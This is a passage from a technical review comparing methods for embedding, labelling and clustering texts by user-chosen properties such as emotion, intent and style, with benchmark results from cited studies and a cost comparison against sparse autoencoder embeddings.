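An instruction-tuned embedding depends on both the text and a written instruction, such as "Represent this message by how the customer feels". Su, Shi and colleagues (2022) introduced one such model, Instructor, in *One Embedder, Any Task*. They wrote instructions for 330 tasks and trained the model to give similar vectors to texts that match for the given task. Across 70 test tasks, 66 of them new to the model, Instructor scored 3.4% higher on average than the previous best results. But the benchmark tested each task on its own texts, so these scores can't show whether the instruction made much difference. Jiang and colleagues later used the large version of Instructor as a baseline.

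A better test is to embed the same texts with two different instructions, as Luo and Chatziafratis (2026) did in *Lend Me Your Eyes*. One of their datasets groups customer messages in threes: a message, another with the same emotion and another with the same intent. The model should place the first message closer to whichever of the other two matches the instruction. If the instruction has no effect, the model is right for one instruction and wrong for the other, which scores 100 out of 200. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B scored 190 with instructions, so it was right about 95% of the time. Newer models can therefore switch between at least some properties, which Instructor failed to do with the maths solutions.

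Luo and Chatziafratis also clustered 2,144 news articles by topic and by country, and scored the clusters with the V-measure, which is 100 when the clusters match the labels exactly. Instructions raised Qwen's combined score from 55.9 to 68.4.

A simple classifier could identify an article's country from its ordinary embedding with 94% to 96% accuracy, even though the articles didn't cluster by country. Luo and Chatziafratis then changed how much each word counted in the embedding, using the attention weights of a chat model that had read the question. This raised the V-measure for country by 15 to 27 points, while the classifier's accuracy hardly changed. For four of the five embedding models, the gain was two to six times larger when the article named the country than when it only implied it. Texts rarely name properties such as their tone, hedging or reasoning style, so this technique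 may help less with those.

Even with an instruction, an embedding can keep much of the text's general content. Cheng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Focusing Condition*, prompted Llama 3 8B to sum up each tweet in one word in terms of its emotion, and used the last hidden state as the embedding. Its average cosine similarity to a general embedding of the same tweet was 0.763. One of their corrections removes the part that the two vectors share:

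v′ = v − (v · u / ‖u‖²) u

Here v is the vector with the condition and u is the vector without it. If v is (3, 4) and u is (2, 0), the result is (0, 4). Applying this operation inside one layer of the model raised the V-measure for emotion from 39.9 to 45.9, compared with 41.3 for E5-Mistral, a trained embedding model. But Cheng and colleagues chose the layer and a scaling factor separately for each dataset, so a user without labelled texts may gain less. A score of 45.9 is still modest, which is consistent with the difficulty Jiang and colleagues had in clustering tweets by emotion.

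Instructions are less reliable in search. In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tested eight embedding models after adding a paraphrase of every query to the collection. When the instruction is to find the answer to a question, a paraphrase of the question is a wrong result. On one question-answering dataset, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranked the right passage first for 72.4% of questions before the paraphrases were added and 1.4% after. Further training that treated such paraphrases as wrong answers raised the 1.4% to 47.0%.

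A text about hedging could mislead a search for hedged texts in the same way. But Myntti and colleagues didn't test clustering, and two of the eight models lost little accuracy on a translation task. *CIM-Embed* (2026) also reports that better clusters don't guarantee reliable switching between instructions for embeddings that combine images and text.

The user can write an instruction for a new property after the model is trained, but clustering by that property requires embedding the whole collection again. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) describes a way to transform general-purpose embeddings to fit an instruction, which could avoid some of this work. For search, the instruction is usually added only to the query, so the stored document vectors stay the same. In both cases, the vectors have no readable dimensions, so the user has to read the results to find out which property determined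 them.

### Descriptions and example phrases

Another approach is to train a retriever to match general descriptions with specific texts. *Description-Based Text Similarity* (Ravfogel, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2023) defines a description as a text that covers some of another text's content in less detail. A search for "an architect designing a building" should find a sentence about Frank Lloyd Wright designing Fallingwater, not one about what architects do.

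To create training data, they had GPT-3 write five valid and five misleading descriptions for each of about 166,000 Wikipedia sentences. They trained one encoder for sentences and another for descriptions. The main part of the training loss is

max(0, 1 + ‖s − p‖² − ‖s − n‖²)

where s is the sentence's vector, p is the vector of a valid description and n is that of a misleading one. If the squared distances are 0.6 and 0.9, the loss is 0.7. It reaches zero only when the misleading description's squared distance is larger by at least 1. The resulting model did better than standard embedding models in tests with human raters, who judged results for 201 descriptions.

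To search for a new property, the user only has to embed one query. But the training descriptions are about the content of sentences, so a query about writing style may not work. Training on descriptions of tone might fix this. The retriever also returns only a similarity score, so the user can't see why a text matched.

Query expansion, which searches with example phrases written by a language model, needs no special training. HyDE, a 2022 method that Ravfogel and colleagues used as a baseline, averages the examples' embeddings into one query vector. Averaging can help by reducing the influence of each example's subject. In a simplified model, example i has the vector h + tᵢ, where h represents the shared property and tᵢ the example's subject. If the subjects are unrelated and their vectors equally long, averaging n examples leaves h unchanged and shrinks the subject part to 1/√n of its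 original length, or about 24% for 18 examples.

The examples should therefore cover varied subjects. But averaging doesn't remove the subject from the texts in the collection, and it can't help if the embedding barely represents the property, as with repetitive loops. Instead of averaging, Jiang and colleagues made a separate ranking for each example and merged the rankings, so the examples' subjects didn't cancel out.

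Query expansion takes roughly one call to a language model and a few embeddings for each new property. The user can read and edit the examples, but can't see which part of an example made a text match. The method ranks texts, so it doesn't by itself divide a collection into clusters.

### Answers to yes-or-no questions

In a question-answer embedding, each dimension is a language model's answer to a question such as "Does the input mention time?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The user can read what each dimension is supposed to measure instead of relying on a guessed label. The answers can still be wrong, especially if the question is vague.

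In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) used the method to predict brain activity in three people listening to podcasts. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions. For one listener, 29 of them gave slightly better predictions than an older readable embedding with 985 dimensions (a correlation of 0.122 compared with 0.118).

The basic method calls a large language model separately for each question about each text. To reduce the number of calls, Benara and colleagues trained a small model to answer all 674 questions in one pass. Its answers matched the larger model's 88.5% of the time, and the average correlation with brain activity fell only from 0.114 to 0.113. But the small model can answer only the questions it was trained on. To add a question about hedging, for example, a user would need to collect answers from a large model and then train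 the small one further.

Another option is to prepare a large set of questions in advance. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) has a language model compare two groups of texts and write questions whose answer should be yes only for the first group. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) extended this in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*. They divided 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, then repeatedly split the clusters until there were 4,996. Their questions are arranged in four levels of 213, 861, 3,462 and 13,914. Software links each specific question to a broader one, such as a question about fly species to one about insects, so a user can read a shorter list.

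Performance improved with the number of questions, but only slightly between the third and fourth levels, while the number of questions a person had to read rose sharply. Oda and colleagues therefore consider the third level the best compromise. However, they predict the answers from each text's dense embedding, so the answers can't recover information the embedding has lost. The clusters also come from dense embeddings, which probably leads to many questions about subjects and few about tone.

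### Embeddings trained for writing style

Most style embeddings are trained on pairs of texts. Rivera Soto and colleagues describe models such as LUAR and STAR, which learn to give similar vectors to texts by the same author. Authors often return to the same subjects, so subject matter can influence these vectors too. CISR reduces this problem by training on texts that share an author but not a topic. StyleDistance uses artificial examples that separate style from topic.

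The difference shows when models judge whether two passages have the same author, a test where guessing scores 50. STAR scored 88.4 on the easiest set and 58.3 on the hardest, where topic gave no help, while CISR scored 79.4 and 65.6. The overall score alone is therefore not enough for choosing a style model that ignores topic.

A style embedding can find texts by the same author more accurately and cheaply than a large language model. In a small test, a version of LUAR, a style embedding, ranked a correct text first 83% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 run cost $22, while LUAR had no API cost.

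These models represent style as a whole, so a user can't use them to compare texts by hedging alone. LISA, a style embedding with readable dimensions, comes closer to allowing this, but its V-measure for clustering was only 12.7, about half of STAR's. Qwen3-Embedding-8B did poorly at style clustering, but that result is weak evidence of how well it would do with an instruction about style.

### Clusters defined by a language model

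A language model can also define the clusters. In *ClusterFusion*, Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read a sample of texts and write a definition for each cluster. GPT-4o then used those definitions to assign every text to a cluster. The user can therefore inspect and edit the definitions that determine each text's cluster.

On 406 YouTube comments about OpenAI's Codex, this method matched the human categories with 66.0% accuracy, compared with 44.5% for the best alternative. Part of the gain came from background information and user preferences that the other methods didn't have, and without them its accuracy was 53.8%. Accuracy rose to 80.0% when GPT-4o received the correct categories, so writing good definitions was a larger problem than applying them. On a set of tweets, ordering the sample so that similar texts were together raised accuracy from 71.6% to 87.1%.

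*Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) lets the user state the criterion in ordinary words and divides the work among several language-model agents. Some propose clusters from different samples, another merges the proposals, and others test the result on new texts and suggest changes. A cheaper model then assigns all the texts to the clusters.

The evaluation used the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Two tests used the same 2,974 requests to a voice assistant, one grouping them by 60 intents and the other by 18 broader domains. The method scored 0.74 for intents and 0.73 for domains, compared with 0.40 and 0.49 for ordinary clustering of embeddings. On Reddit comments grouped by 27 emotions, it scored only 0.08, which was the highest score in the comparison but close to chance.

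Each new criterion requires new definitions and another pass over the collection. Changing a definition can also mean assigning the texts again.

### What 40 properties cost

Labelling 10,000 texts for 40 properties takes 400,000 judgements. Asking ten questions per call reduces the calls to 40,000, but the model still makes all 400,000 judgements. An SAE embedding needs 10,000 passes of the reader model, one per text, and then a choice of latents for each property.

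Computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the number of parameters the model uses. The table is based on assumed lengths of 300 tokens per text, 20 per question or instruction, and another 100 for the fixed instructions in each labelling call. It excludes the short answers and the small amount of computation needed to choose latents.

| Method | Tokens read | Parameters | Computation compared with the SAE embedding |
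|---|---|---|---|
| SAE embedding | 3 million | 70 billion | 1 |
| Labelling, one question per call | 168 million | 70 billion | 56 |
| Labelling, 40 questions per call | 12 million | 70 billion | 4 |
| Labelling, 40 questions per call | 12 million | 8 billion | 0.46 |
| Instruction-tuned embedding, 40 passes | 128 million | 0.6 billion | 0.37 |

Using sparse autoencoder activations no longer saves computation if a model much smaller than Llama can label the texts. Labelling takes less computation if the labelling model has fewer than 17.5 billion parameters when answering 40 questions per call, or fewer than 1.25 billion when answering one. Stopping Llama after layer 50 of 80 would lower these limits to about 11 billion and 0.8 billion. However, a small model may make more mistakes, particularly when answering 40 questions at once.

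Prices are low for a collection of 10,000 texts. Löwe and Silcock paid $22 for GPT-5-mini to assign about 82,000 mostly short texts to clusters, or about $2.70 per 10,000. At that rate, 40 passes over 10,000 texts would cost about $107. Embedding the 82,000 texts cost $0.39, so 40 embedding passes over 10,000 would cost about $1.90. Longer texts would cost more. Designing the clusters would add to the cost, and came to between $224 and $292 for all seven datasets at ordinary API rates.

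For 10,000 texts, accuracy may therefore matter more than price. For a million texts, the 40 labelling passes would cost nearly $11,000, so reusing one set of SAE embeddings becomes more attractive. The saving also grows with each new property users choose. When Jiang and colleagues looked for differences between datasets, methods based only on language models cost two to eight times as much as SAE embeddings, partly because they had to process the answers again for every comparison.

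### When another method is the better choice

A classifier on hidden states is usually the best choice for one known property with labelled examples, as the results of Kantamneni and colleagues suggest. A user without labels can have a language model label some texts. Oda and colleagues used 100 labelled texts per question. At that rate, 40 properties would need 4,000 judgements instead of 400,000. Rare properties would need more examples or a deliberate search for positive examples.

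Direct labelling makes sense when the collection is small or each decision matters, because the model can apply a detailed definition to the whole text. For example, it can distinguish an answer that hedges its main conclusion from one that says "perhaps" in passing, which a max-pooled latent may fail to do. A current instruction-tuned embedding is an inexpensive first option for grouping texts by emotion or intent.

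A user who doesn't yet have a list of properties can start with an SAE embedding and switch methods later. For example, if the latents suggest that some answers become apologetic after a correction, the user can define that behaviour precisely and have a language model check answers for it. This takes 10,000 judgements for the whole collection, or 500 to estimate from a random sample how common the behaviour is.
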